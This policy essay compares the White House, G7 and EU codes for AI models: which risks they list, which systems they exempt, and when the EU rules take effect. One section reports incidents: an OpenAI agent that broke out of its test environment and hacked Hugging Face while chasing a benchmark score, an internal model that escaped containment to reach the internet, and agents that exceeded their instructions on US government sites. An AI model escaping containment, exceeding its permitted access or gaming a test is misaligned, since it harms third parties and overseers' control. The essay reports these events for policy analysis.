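Many rights lawyers would object to the calculation itself because it assumes that enough lost jobs can equal a death. The European Commission avoids such sums in a method it has given to EU-funded AI researchers. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that researchers rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right separately, without numerical scores or averaging across rights, so a good result on privacy cannot cancel out a bad one on discrimination. Under this method, a company with two serious risks and one testing team would still have to decide which risk to examine first.

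### Whether the evidence for severe risks is still missing

CDT Europe's claim that severe risks lacked evidence was reasonable in 2024. It relied on an academic survey from February of that year and a US government report from July, both about models that anyone can download. But the claim also covered "imminent" models, and for cyberattacks that part was out of date within sixteen months.

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The newsletter Superintelligence Europe reported that, in controlled tests, the model found and exploited software flaws on its own and carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, including Amazon, Apple and JP Morgan Chase, to strengthen their defences. The restriction offered only limited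 protection. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK can learn from Anthropic's Mythos* noted that OpenAI soon announced a similarly capable model with far looser access. A 2026 policy paper in the register of the Council of the EU predicts that criminals will gain such abilities over time as open-source models improve.

Evidence about loss of control now also comes from outside the laboratory. In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models left its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agent had been trying to score well on a cybersecurity test. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quoted Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, who rejected the idea that the agent had gone rogue. In his view, it did what OpenAI had asked and found a way to cheat. His distinction matters for theories about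 what AI systems want, but Hugging Face's systems were breached either way.

OpenAI halted development after that attack and again in September. The second pause followed an incident on 20 September in which, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites during the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that one group of agents found keys to Department of Education data, and another copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Neither case appeared to expose confidential information. Training resumed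 on 1 October, and OpenAI now keeps its most advanced training runs off the live internet, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

Under CDT Europe's rule, these events justify moving cyberattacks towards the top of the list. They justify a smaller change for loss of control, because developers have now failed to contain their systems outside a planned test, but no catastrophic harm resulted. They have no direct bearing on biological weapons, so resolving CDT Europe's doubts about that risk would require other evidence.

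Ranking risks by the evidence available in December 2024 would have given companies the least encouragement to test for cyberattacks in the months before models became able to carry them out. CDT Europe would have kept the risk on the list, so companies could not have ignored it, but its low rank would still have mattered if, as the group argued, companies read the order as a set of priorities.

### Growing evidence of harm to chatbot users

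Evidence of present-day harms has grown over the same period. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces users' delusions, gives dangerous medical advice, helps people plan violent attacks and coaches users, including teenagers, to harm themselves. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and there are dozens of private suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

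OpenAI answered that its product has age-specific protections that many others lack. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) pointed out that the company had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and that all the incidents in the states' complaints may predate it. In October, however, the watchdog group Common Sense Media said that some of the new protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it had a safe product for teenagers. The states' claims are still allegations, but they concern identifiable people and a product on sale, and courts can examine records of what the chatbot told its users, whereas no such evidence exists for a pandemic that has not happened.

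In its 2024 requests, CDT Europe did not mention chatbots' effect on users' mental health, which is now the subject of some of the most prominent litigation against an AI company. Ranking risks by existing evidence can therefore miss new present-day harms as well as new catastrophic ones. A code needs a way to add risks as evidence arrives, whoever writes the first list.

The states' complaints cover both present-day harms and long-term risks. Alongside the claims about children, the states accuse OpenAI of creating agents that hacked other companies and lied to users, and Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". For a consumer protection lawyer, both sets of claims support the same charge, that OpenAI told customers its products were adequately tested when they were not.

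### Divisions within civil society

Some non-profits give priority to catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, organised an open letter in March 2023 that asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Like the White House commitments that companies made four months later, the request covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. Both the institute and the companies therefore distinguished future systems from existing ones, although the institute wanted to pause work that the companies wanted to continue.

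In November 2026 three other groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders about the most advanced models (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They argued that dangerous cyberattack abilities and loss-of-control incidents had transformed systemic risk during the year. They asked for full enforcement of the AI Act and the code of practice, with fines and removal from the market if necessary. Because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, the groups also wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. They distrust the companies as much as the signatories of the 2023 letter did, but they are concerned with different dangers.

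Other groups want codes to address both long-term risks and present-day harms. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) asked the drafters of the EU code to list "fundamental rights violations at scale" as a systemic risk and to require risk assessments for all general-purpose models before release. When a later draft made assessing risks to fundamental rights optional, CAIDP called the change unacceptable and insisted that the code should advance rights and safety together.

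Some campaigners regard long-term risk as a distraction, but the 2023 letter was more moderate. Its signatories wrote that dealing with present problems would "lay the foundations for managing future risks". This is plausible for institutions, since a regulator that has learned to demand incident reports about chatbots can also demand them about AI agents that escape human control. It is less plausible for the technical work, because a test for biased CV rankings does not show whether a model can hack into a bank's systems.

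Groups that agree about present-day harms can still disagree about remedies. CDT Europe wanted the code to spare open-source developers unnecessary burdens, and preferred safeguards that do not depend on filtering content. 5Rights proposes certifying every product that children are likely to use, which would be difficult for volunteers who publish a model that anyone can download and alter. In November 2026 CDT Europe's deputy director, Laura Lázaro Cabrera, became co-chair of the AI Act's Advisory Forum, where she represents non-commercial views. According to Uuk's account of the meeting, the forum is considering work on AI companions or AI agents, and the choice could matter to groups on both sides.

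Campaigners for children and critics of frontier developers share one demand, that someone other than the company approve a dangerous product before release. Tech Policy Press observed that the AI Act requires an assessment before sale for high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, but not for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A company can therefore release a model like Mythos in the EU without prior approval, while a CV-ranking tool will need an assessment first once the delayed high-risk rules apply.

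## Which risks a code obliges companies to look for

Most AI codes list risks that companies promise to examine. The White House and G7 lists have little legal weight and include concerns from both camps. In the EU code, the amount of work a company must do on a risk depends on where the risk appears on the list. Companies, campaigners and legislators argued over that list for eight months.

### The White House and G7 lists

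In the White House commitments of July 2023, companies promised to "red-team" their new models, which means having people attack a model to find its faults. They agreed to give particular attention to five subjects. G7 officials kept the same subjects in the same order in their own code three months later, and added to them.

| Risk | White House, July 2023 | G7, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 1st: biological, chemical, radiological | 1st: adds nuclear |
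| Cyberattacks | 2nd | 2nd |
| Control of physical systems | 3rd | 3rd: adds critical infrastructure |
| Models that copy themselves | 4th | 4th: adds models that train other models |
| Bias and discrimination | 5th | 5th: adds breaches of privacy law |
| Disinformation and threats to human rights | Not on the testing list | 6th |
| Chain reactions that harm a whole city or community | Not on the testing list | 7th |

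Discrimination is on both lists, so neither covers only long-term risks. In the White House text, companies also make a separate promise to research bias, discrimination and privacy.

Neither text ranks the risks, but that matters less than how loosely the commitments are worded. Organisations that follow the G7 code commit to "devote attention to" the listed risks "as appropriate". A developer could spend six months on weapons tests and an afternoon on bias and still claim to have complied. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, wrote that the G7 code "explicitly requires" companies to assess and reduce risks of bias and loss of privacy, which is too strong for a voluntary text. They are right, however, that governments had already agreed internationally to list such risks for advanced AI.

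### The EU list from draft to draft

The AI Act defines systemic risks broadly and leaves the code to specify them. The AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, chose independent experts to write the text. The Commission published their first draft on 14 November 2024. The second followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025, according to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The final version appeared on 10 July.

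In the table below, "required" means that every signatory had to treat the risk as systemic. "Considered" means that signatories had to consider whether it was systemic, and "optional" means that the drafters largely left that decision to each company.

| Risk | First draft, Nov 2024 | Second draft, Dec 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Required, if large-scale and illegal | Required, if large-scale and illegal | Optional | Considered, as a risk to fundamental rights |
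| Other fundamental rights, such as privacy | Optional | Considered | Optional | Considered |
| Weapons | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Cyber offence | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Loss of control | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Manipulation | Required | Required | Required | Required |

The first draft had one more required risk, the use of AI to automate AI research, which the drafters feared could speed up development unpredictably. They had not decided what to do about AI-generated child sexual abuse material and asked for advice.

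Some companies disliked this first list for much the same reason as CDT Europe, which wanted risks ranked by the evidence for them. Hugging Face complained in *EU AI Act* (2024) that the list gave too much space to "remote and speculative risks" as a few large developers defined them. It thought systemic harm was more likely to come from hasty commercial use, for example if faulty AI-written code caused an outage like the one the security firm CrowdStrike caused worldwide in 2024. It also argued that the emphasis on remote risks would hurt small developers most, because they depend on shared research and little of it covered those risks.

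Hugging Face called loss of control "a speculative notion without a clear definition or threat model". Nineteen months later, OpenAI's escaped agent broke into Hugging Face. The disagreement over whether that agent had gone rogue partly supports the complaint about definitions, but the danger was much less remote than the company had supposed.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) kept discrimination on the required list and moved it from last place to fourth, above "loss of human oversight", which now included automated AI research. It also kept the words "large-scale" and "illegal", which CDT Europe had asked to have removed. It put privacy, surveillance, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent on a new list of "additional risks for consideration".

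The criteria that the drafters published with this list help explain why discrimination's place on it was insecure. Several of them favour harms that happen quickly, cannot be undone, or can be inflicted on many people by a few. Discrimination in hiring can spread from one product to the next, which was another criterion, but it usually happens slowly and does not depend on a small group of malicious people. It met the practical criteria better, since it is recognised in international texts and researchers already know how to measure it.

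In March 2025 the drafters moved discrimination to the optional list, where it joined free expression, privacy, child sexual abuse material, the environment and democratic processes. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues reported that only weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation remained compulsory. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025), would commit signatories to "selecting" the systemic risks significant enough to deserve further work.

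The change had practical consequences. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) explained that companies had to define severity levels for each compulsory risk, including a level they would consider unacceptable. Outside assessors only had to examine the risks that the company had identified. If a developer left discrimination off its list, it would set no limit for it, and no outside assessor would have to question the omission.

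Accounts differ on when the two-level list began. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues date it to the first draft, while Torchio and Goodger's *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025) and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* date it to the second. The first draft, in November, already separated the risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic from others that they "may identify", but the drafters did not give those others their own list until the second draft, in December.

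That December list was stronger than the sentence it replaced, because signatories would "commit to considering" everything on it. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, as calling the lower level optional, but that fits the March draft better than the December one.

### The Google and Microsoft papers

After the second draft, Google and Microsoft sent confidential papers to EU member states. Corporate Europe Observatory, which saw the papers together with the German group LobbyControl, reports that both companies asked the EU in identical words to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional risks. The drafters made that change in the next draft.

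Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the companies "got their way". Identical wording is good evidence that the companies coordinated, or at least worked from a common text, but it is not evidence of what persuaded the drafters. The papers went to national governments, and Corporate Europe Observatory does not show that the drafters read them. The drafters could have learned of the request in other ways, since they met national officials and held workshops for model providers that both companies were invited to. They also received 336 written submissions on the second draft. Corporate Europe Observatory printed no reply from either company.

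The drafters explained that they read the Act as tying systemic risk to advanced capabilities and thought other laws dealt better with risks to rights. They also wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used, according to an explanatory note quoted in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from campaign groups and academics.

The letter's signatories replied that only one of the company frameworks cited in that note seriously tried to address human rights and child sexual abuse material. Google's and Meta's frameworks left out bias and discrimination. If the drafters started from those documents, discrimination was at a disadvantage before any lobbying of governments began. Hugging Face had already suggested in December that the drafters had chosen risks that large developers were willing to discuss.

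Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues also report that a participant at a workshop in March described a need to reduce the requirements on companies so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. They could not name the speaker because of the meeting's confidentiality rule.

The papers are still important evidence about the companies. The companies rarely oppose work on present-day harms in public, but in these papers two of the largest developers privately asked for a code to make looking for one such harm optional.

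### Whether wide use alone can create a systemic risk

The drafters took literally the condition in Article 3(65) of the AI Act that a systemic risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. On that reading, helping a novice make a pathogen qualifies because weaker models cannot do it, but marking down women's CVs does not, since much simpler software did that years ago.

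On 25 March 2025, seven current or former members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act, from the centre-right to the Greens, wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states, also signed. They accused the drafters of confusing the test for which models fall under the strict rules with the risks that providers of those models must assess.

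A model can qualify for the strict rules through its capabilities, or because the Commission decides, based on criteria such as the number of users, that it has an equivalent impact. Once a model qualifies, the negotiators argued, its provider must assess risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For example, they said, a provider could seriously damage democracy without any new technical ability if it adopted extreme political positions while businesses and the public relied on its model. They asked Virkkunen to reject the code if the drafters did not correct it.

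Within days, campaigners made the same argument to Virkkunen in *Civil society's urgent warning*. Groups that worry about different dangers signed it, including 5Rights, Article 19 and CDT Europe, as well as Pour Demain and The Future Society, which later pressed EU leaders about cyberattacks and loss of control.

Both letters relied on Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Under that recital, systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and they include harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy. Laura Caroli, who co-wrote *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, helped write the Act as a parliamentary adviser. The paper explains that legislators deliberately took the recital's account of systemic risk from the G7 code. Since the Act also requires codes of practice to take account of international approaches, the critics could argue that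 the drafters had dropped a risk the EU had already accepted elsewhere.

The drafters have the better case on the wording of Article 3(65) alone. In the definition, reach is one reason why a risk may have a significant impact on the EU market, but the risk must still be specific to advanced capabilities. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it, and legislators' later statements about their intentions count for less than the text they enacted.

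The drafters' reading fits the rest of the Act less well. If every systemic risk had to come from the most advanced capabilities, a model that the Commission designated only because it had many users might have no systemic risks to assess, and the designation would achieve very little. CDT found that this reading is also inconsistent with the Act's requirement that providers of these models report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A company would have to report such a breach after it happened but might never have to look for the risk beforehand.

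CDT also disputed the claim that discrimination has nothing to do with advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models processed African American English better than smaller ones but produced output that was more prejudiced against its speakers. This is one finding about one dialect, and weaker models discriminate too, so it would not satisfy someone who thinks a systemic risk must be unique to the most advanced models. But few of the compulsory risks would meet that standard either, since people hacked computers and manipulated elections long before language models existed.

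Hugging Face suggested a different connection, that large-scale discrimination does depend on high-impact capabilities because nobody would give decisions to a model that seemed incapable of making them. A welfare office, for example, might let a model decide claims because it appears able to understand a person's whole history and the relevant law. The argument is persuasive for decisions that require reading long files, but weaker for simple scoring, which governments handed to much cruder algorithms years ago.

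In a note in the second draft, the AI Office had warned that systemic risk had to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that did not sign the code, and that parts of the list might belong in its own guidelines instead. The negotiators complained that a voluntary code was narrowing a law that Parliament and the member states had agreed. No court had ruled on the definition of systemic risk when the drafters finished.

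### Whether other laws protect people from model bias

The drafters' second reason for the March change was that risks to rights were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". CDT reviewed the laws the drafters had in mind and found gaps in each.

The AI Act's high-risk rules, which are the most relevant to the CV-ranking tool in the earlier example, oblige the software firm that makes the tool to manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by giving its customers technical information. CDT argued that a bias in the underlying model would fall outside this duty, because redesigning the tool does not change the model. This goes slightly too far, since the firm could correct for some of the bias or choose another model. But the March draft did not oblige developers to tell such firms how they had looked for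 bias in their data, so the firm would have had little help in finding the bias.

Many products also fall outside the high-risk rules. Those rules would probably not apply to a chatbot that gives career advice but does not rank job applicants, even though it could steer women away from engineering.

The other laws are narrower. The Digital Services Act requires only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights, so a model developer has that duty only if it also runs such a service. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest digital companies' market power, does not require companies to assess risks to rights. Data protection law applies to some models, but regulators decide which ones case by case, and it protects people's data more directly than it protects them from prejudice.

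The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, defended duties on developers. Its director, Gaia Marcus, compared general-purpose models to engines that power thousands of applications, and argued that setting safety standards for the engine makes more sense than certifying each car built around it. European regulators approve whole vehicles as well as engines, so the comparison supports duties for both models and applications, as the hiring example does.

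The drafters' argument has weakened since they made it, because legislators have postponed the high-risk rules for hiring tools.

### What the final code requires

The drafters gave their critics part of what they wanted. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) kept the four compulsory risks from March: weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. But signatories now also commit to "identifying" any other systemic risks through a set process, which starts from broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights.

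Measure 2.1 of the code, the clause on identifying risks, still distinguishes between two groups of systemic risks. A signatory must always include the four specified risks, but it includes others only if its own analysis leads to them. Torchio and Goodger, who analysed the code for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, thought the code had ended this distinction and welcomed the change.

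Suppose a developer is about to release a model that many recruitment firms will use. The developer first lists the potentially systemic risks that could stem from the model. It has to consider published research, its experience with earlier models, serious incidents and near misses, and relevant information from the AI Office. Hiring bias would be hard to leave off the list at this stage, because audits have already found it in general-purpose models.

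The developer then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. If it decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, it must write scenarios of how the harm could happen, evaluate the model, estimate the risk and judge whether it is acceptable. Otherwise, its work on discrimination under this chapter can end there. The developer must always take these steps for biological weapons, however unlikely it thinks an attack is.

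Signatories have most of their discretion in that decision. The drafters ask companies to resolve doubts about the list in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm and the definition in Article 3(65). That definition contains the disputed words about high-impact capabilities, so a company could still rely on them to leave out discrimination.

The company would have to be ready to defend that choice. According to Torchio and Goodger, companies must document the process in their reports to the AI Office and publish summaries of their findings. Following the code does not prove compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had overlooked a systemic risk.

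The required analysis can also cover harms that nobody listed in 2024. Torchio and Goodger expect it to include mental health, and they point to reports of chatbots that encouraged delusions and self-harm by agreeing with whatever users told them. US states made similar allegations in their 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI, and a signatory could hardly ignore them when it next lists its risks. Signatories must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year after release, and sooner if they have reason to think the frameworks are no longer adequate.

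One of the chapter's opening principles favours long-term risks. Where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty is no reason to ignore a serious danger. They also agree to consider how quickly models are improving and spreading when they identify risks. CDT Europe had wanted the most speculative risks at the bottom of the list, but under this principle a company cannot dismiss a risk only because evidence is limited. Child-protection groups could also use it to argue for examining the effects of AI companions on children, since long-term research on those is scarce too.

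### How each side received it

Most of the large developers signed the code, including Google and Microsoft, whose request about discrimination the final list partly meets. xAI accepted the chapter that contains the list, so the list was evidently not its main objection to the code. Meta refused to sign and thought the code went beyond the AI Act. Torchio and Goodger report that some experts agreed that it did.

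Many civil society groups thought the code still failed to protect people's rights and gave companies too much leeway. Torchio and Goodger shared some of these concerns but called the result "an acceptable compromise". They want the AI Office to add more specific fundamental rights risks, such as discrimination, when it reviews the code, which they expect it to do by 2027.

The AI Office could influence companies before then, because signatories must take account of relevant information it has published when drawing up their lists of risks. If it announced that hiring bias in general-purpose models can be a systemic risk, companies would still not have to list discrimination, but they would find it much harder to justify leaving it out.

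## Which AI systems a code covers and which it exempts

A code's list of risks matters only for the systems the code covers. Even if the EU code named hiring bias, it would still not cover the software that ranks applicants. The White House, the G7 and the EU each set a different scope, and all three left out most of the systems in the campaigners' examples.

### The White House scope clause

The clearest exemption for existing systems is a sentence in the White House commitments of July 2023. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models (which produce text, images or other content) that are "overall more powerful" than any then released. The White House named GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models a new one would have to surpass.

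The clause limits five of the eight commitments:

| Commitment | Limited to more powerful models? |
|---|---|
| 1. Test models for misuse, societal risks and national security risks | Yes |
| 2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies | No |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Yes |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | Yes |
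| 5. Mark AI-generated sound and images | Yes |
| 6. Publish reports on abilities, limits and effects on fairness | Yes |
| 7. Give priority to research on bias, discrimination and privacy | No |
| 8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | No |

The seventh commitment is the closest to what civil society groups wanted, and it has no exemption for existing systems, but it commits signatories only to doing research. A signatory that sells a chatbot to recruiters could meet it by funding a study of bias in recruitment, without testing the chatbot. The promises easiest for an outsider to check, such as publishing a report with each major release, apply only to more powerful models.

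The White House did not explain how to measure whether a model is "overall more powerful". A new model that was much better at hacking but worse at everything else might not qualify. It is also unclear whether the comparison is with the models of July 2023, as the named examples suggest, or with the best models on the day of release. If it is with the models of July 2023, the exemption has little effect now, because the leading developers' main models have long surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in April 2025. If it is with the best models on the day of release, a company can release any number of cheaper, less powerful models without doing the promised tests.

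Eight more companies, including Adobe, Cohere and IBM, joined in September 2023. The White House text they signed, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, limits the same five commitments to models more advanced than any the company itself had produced. This is stricter than the July wording for a company whose best model was much weaker than GPT-4. Its next improvement would be covered, whereas under the July wording it could have kept releasing weaker models indefinitely. Everything the company already sold was still exempt. The later text also narrows the testing promise to risks relevant to a model's capabilities and use, so a company that makes only image generators would have little reason to test for help with pathogens.

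### The G7's wording and the EU's thresholds

The G7 addressed its October 2023 code to organisations that develop "the most advanced AI systems". It set no numerical threshold for this category and did not exempt systems already released. It also asked organisations to look for weaknesses and misuse after deployment, so a developer that followed the code in 2023 would have applied it to GPT-4. However, a system can drop out of the category as better ones appear. GPT-4 was among the most advanced when the G7 published the code and is now well behind the best systems, though a business that built a product on it may still use it.

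The EU uses the amount of computation in training to classify AI models. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text on classification.

For a typical language model, engineers estimate the training computation as

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

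where parameters are the numbers the model learns and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ and is above it. The Commission's guidelines require estimates to be accurate only to within 30%, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, so the first developer could not be certain which side of the line it was on.

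A lower threshold helps to determine whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set it at 10²³ operations for models that generate language, or that turn text into images or video. Even above that figure, a model that can do only a narrow set of tasks is outside the rules, and the Commission's examples include models for transcribing speech and forecasting the weather. By the same reasoning, a system that only scores welfare claims for signs of fraud is not a general-purpose model, however many people it affects.

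The European Commission calls training computation "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before the model exists. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the higher threshold, and can then argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider must prove this, and the duties continue to apply if the Commission is not persuaded.

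The higher threshold dates from 2023, and developers have since used far more computation. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably cross it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and governments. If the threshold were raised to 10²⁶, existing models between the old and new thresholds would lose the presumption of systemic risk, and their providers could stop assessing them unless the models qualified in some other way.

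The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the criteria, which include the model's size, data, training computation and reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A modest model that thousands of recruitment firms relied on could therefore qualify. This power fits the concerns of rights groups better than any other part of the model rules, but it takes effect only if the Commission chooses to designate each model individually.

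The rules for model providers mostly don't apply to firms that adapt someone else's model. In the Commission's view, such a firm becomes a model provider only if its changes use more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model at the threshold of 10²⁵ operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, far more than a small company that sells recruitment software could pay for.

### Four systems under the three codes

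The table shows how each code applies to GPT-4 as it was in 2023, GPT-5, the CV-ranking tool from the earlier example, and a welfare office's fraud-scoring system. The last column shows the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses.

| System | White House, July 2023 | G7 code | EU code | EU high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in 2023 | Exempt from the five limited commitments | Covered | Covered, but compliance due only by August 2027 | Do not apply to the model itself |
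| GPT-5, released August 2025 | Covered | Covered | Covered, at once if it counts as a new model | Do not apply to the model itself |
| CV-ranking tool | Not covered | Not covered | Only the underlying model | From December 2027; tools already on sale exempt until significantly redesigned |
| Welfare-fraud scoring | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | From December 2027; public authorities' existing systems by August 2030 |

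OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training computation. The research group Epoch AI estimated it at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which would put it above the EU's higher threshold. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, five days after the model rules began to apply. Whether it had to comply from its first day depends on whether it came from a new training run. According to Orrick, the Commission treats all further work by the same provider on one large training run as part of the same model, even after release. A developer could therefore keep improving a model from July 2025 and still have until August 2027 to comply.

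None of the three codes covers the welfare system or the hiring tool, apart from the language model the hiring tool is built on. This is partly because of the view that deployers, not developers, should answer for harms that arise in use. In the EU, the high-risk rules were supposed to cover what the code left out, so when those rules take effect matters more than what the code exempts.

### Reasons to exempt existing systems

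Exempting existing systems is easiest to justify for duties that a company can carry out properly only while training a model. A developer that did not record its data sources in 2022 may be unable to identify them now. Retraining a large model can cost tens of millions of euros, and "unlearning", or removing the influence of particular data from a finished model, is still unreliable.

The Commission accepted much of this argument. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2025), it does not expect providers to retrain older models or make them unlearn data if that is impossible, if information about the data is unavailable, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden. A provider that relies on this exemption must disclose and justify any gaps.

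Companies also need to know which rules apply when they invest. A software firm that built a product on GPT-4 in 2023 expected the model to remain available on roughly the same terms. If a new duty had led OpenAI to withdraw it, the firm would have had to rebuild and recheck its product, even though neither company had broken any rule that existed when they started.

The difficulty of retesting old models is a weaker reason to exempt them. A developer can run a new test on an old model as easily as on a new one, and it has records of how people use the old model. The expense adds up for a company with many models on sale, but submitting 1,000 pairs of CVs to a chatbot is cheap, and the company could start with its most widely used models.

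### Reasons to include them

Civil society groups point out that the systems affecting people are those already in use. A promise about a model due in 2027 does not help an applicant whom software rejected in 2026. Dario Amodei has remarked that nobody knows what a system can do until millions of people have it, which also suggests that a first round of tests before release is not enough.

An exemption for existing systems also lasts much longer in some markets than in others. Developers replace their leading models every year or so, so the White House clause soon stopped exempting most leading models. But an employer or a welfare office may keep the same software for a decade. Biased hiring tools and fraud-scoring systems are among the campaigners' main examples, so the exemption harms their cause most in the area they care about most.

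Exempting existing systems also rewards companies for releasing a product before the deadline. The usual remedy is to give those systems extra time to comply instead of a permanent exemption, as the EU did for general-purpose models. Another option is to require tests and disclosure for existing systems but not retraining, which would answer most objections about cost. The Commission's guidance on older models is close to this second option.

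### The EU timetable

The EU's deadlines depend on whether a rule concerns an AI model or a use of AI, and on when the product reached the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give the dates for models, and the July 2026 regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI gives the dates for uses.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models released from this date |
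| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce the model rules; duties to tell people about chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for making intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; older content generators must mark their output |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and public benefits (originally August 2026) |
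| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for systems that public authorities already used |

Enforcement began a year before the older models had to comply. In December 2026, for example, the Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules with a model released in September 2025, but not yet with one released in July 2025. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

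The original Act exempted high-risk systems that were on the market before August 2026, unless their makers later changed the design significantly. The Omnibus moved that cut-off to December 2027, so systems released in the sixteen months between will also qualify. According to the regulation's preamble, the exemption depends on when the first unit went on the market, and later units of the same type and model stay exempt as long as the design does not change.

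In the hiring example, the software firm could sell its CV-ranking tool to one supermarket in November 2027 and offer the same tool to hundreds of other employers in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. A significant change to the tool's design would end the exemption. Such changes may be frequent, because software firms update their products and developers retire the models those products run on. But a firm that wants to stay exempt has a reason to avoid significant changes, even ones that would make its rankings fairer.

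The rules are stricter for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by August 2030 even if nobody has changed them. It may be almost four more years before the high-risk rules protect someone whom an existing welfare system wrongly flags for fraud, but they may never protect a job applicant from an older tool that a private employer uses.

### Why the high-risk rules were late

Campaigners blame the postponement on lobbying. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked the Commission to pause the model rules and the high-risk rules for two years. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. In November the Financial Times reported that the Commission was considering delays under pressure from large technology companies and the US government. The Commission proposed the Omnibus later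 that month. More than 120 civil society groups called the EU's plans for its digital laws the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history.

The companies had openly asked for a delay, arguing that the EU's rules were unclear, overlapped with one another and would hold back European industry. The delay benefited banks as well as AI developers. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks, which use AI to score applicants for credit, welcomed the extra time.

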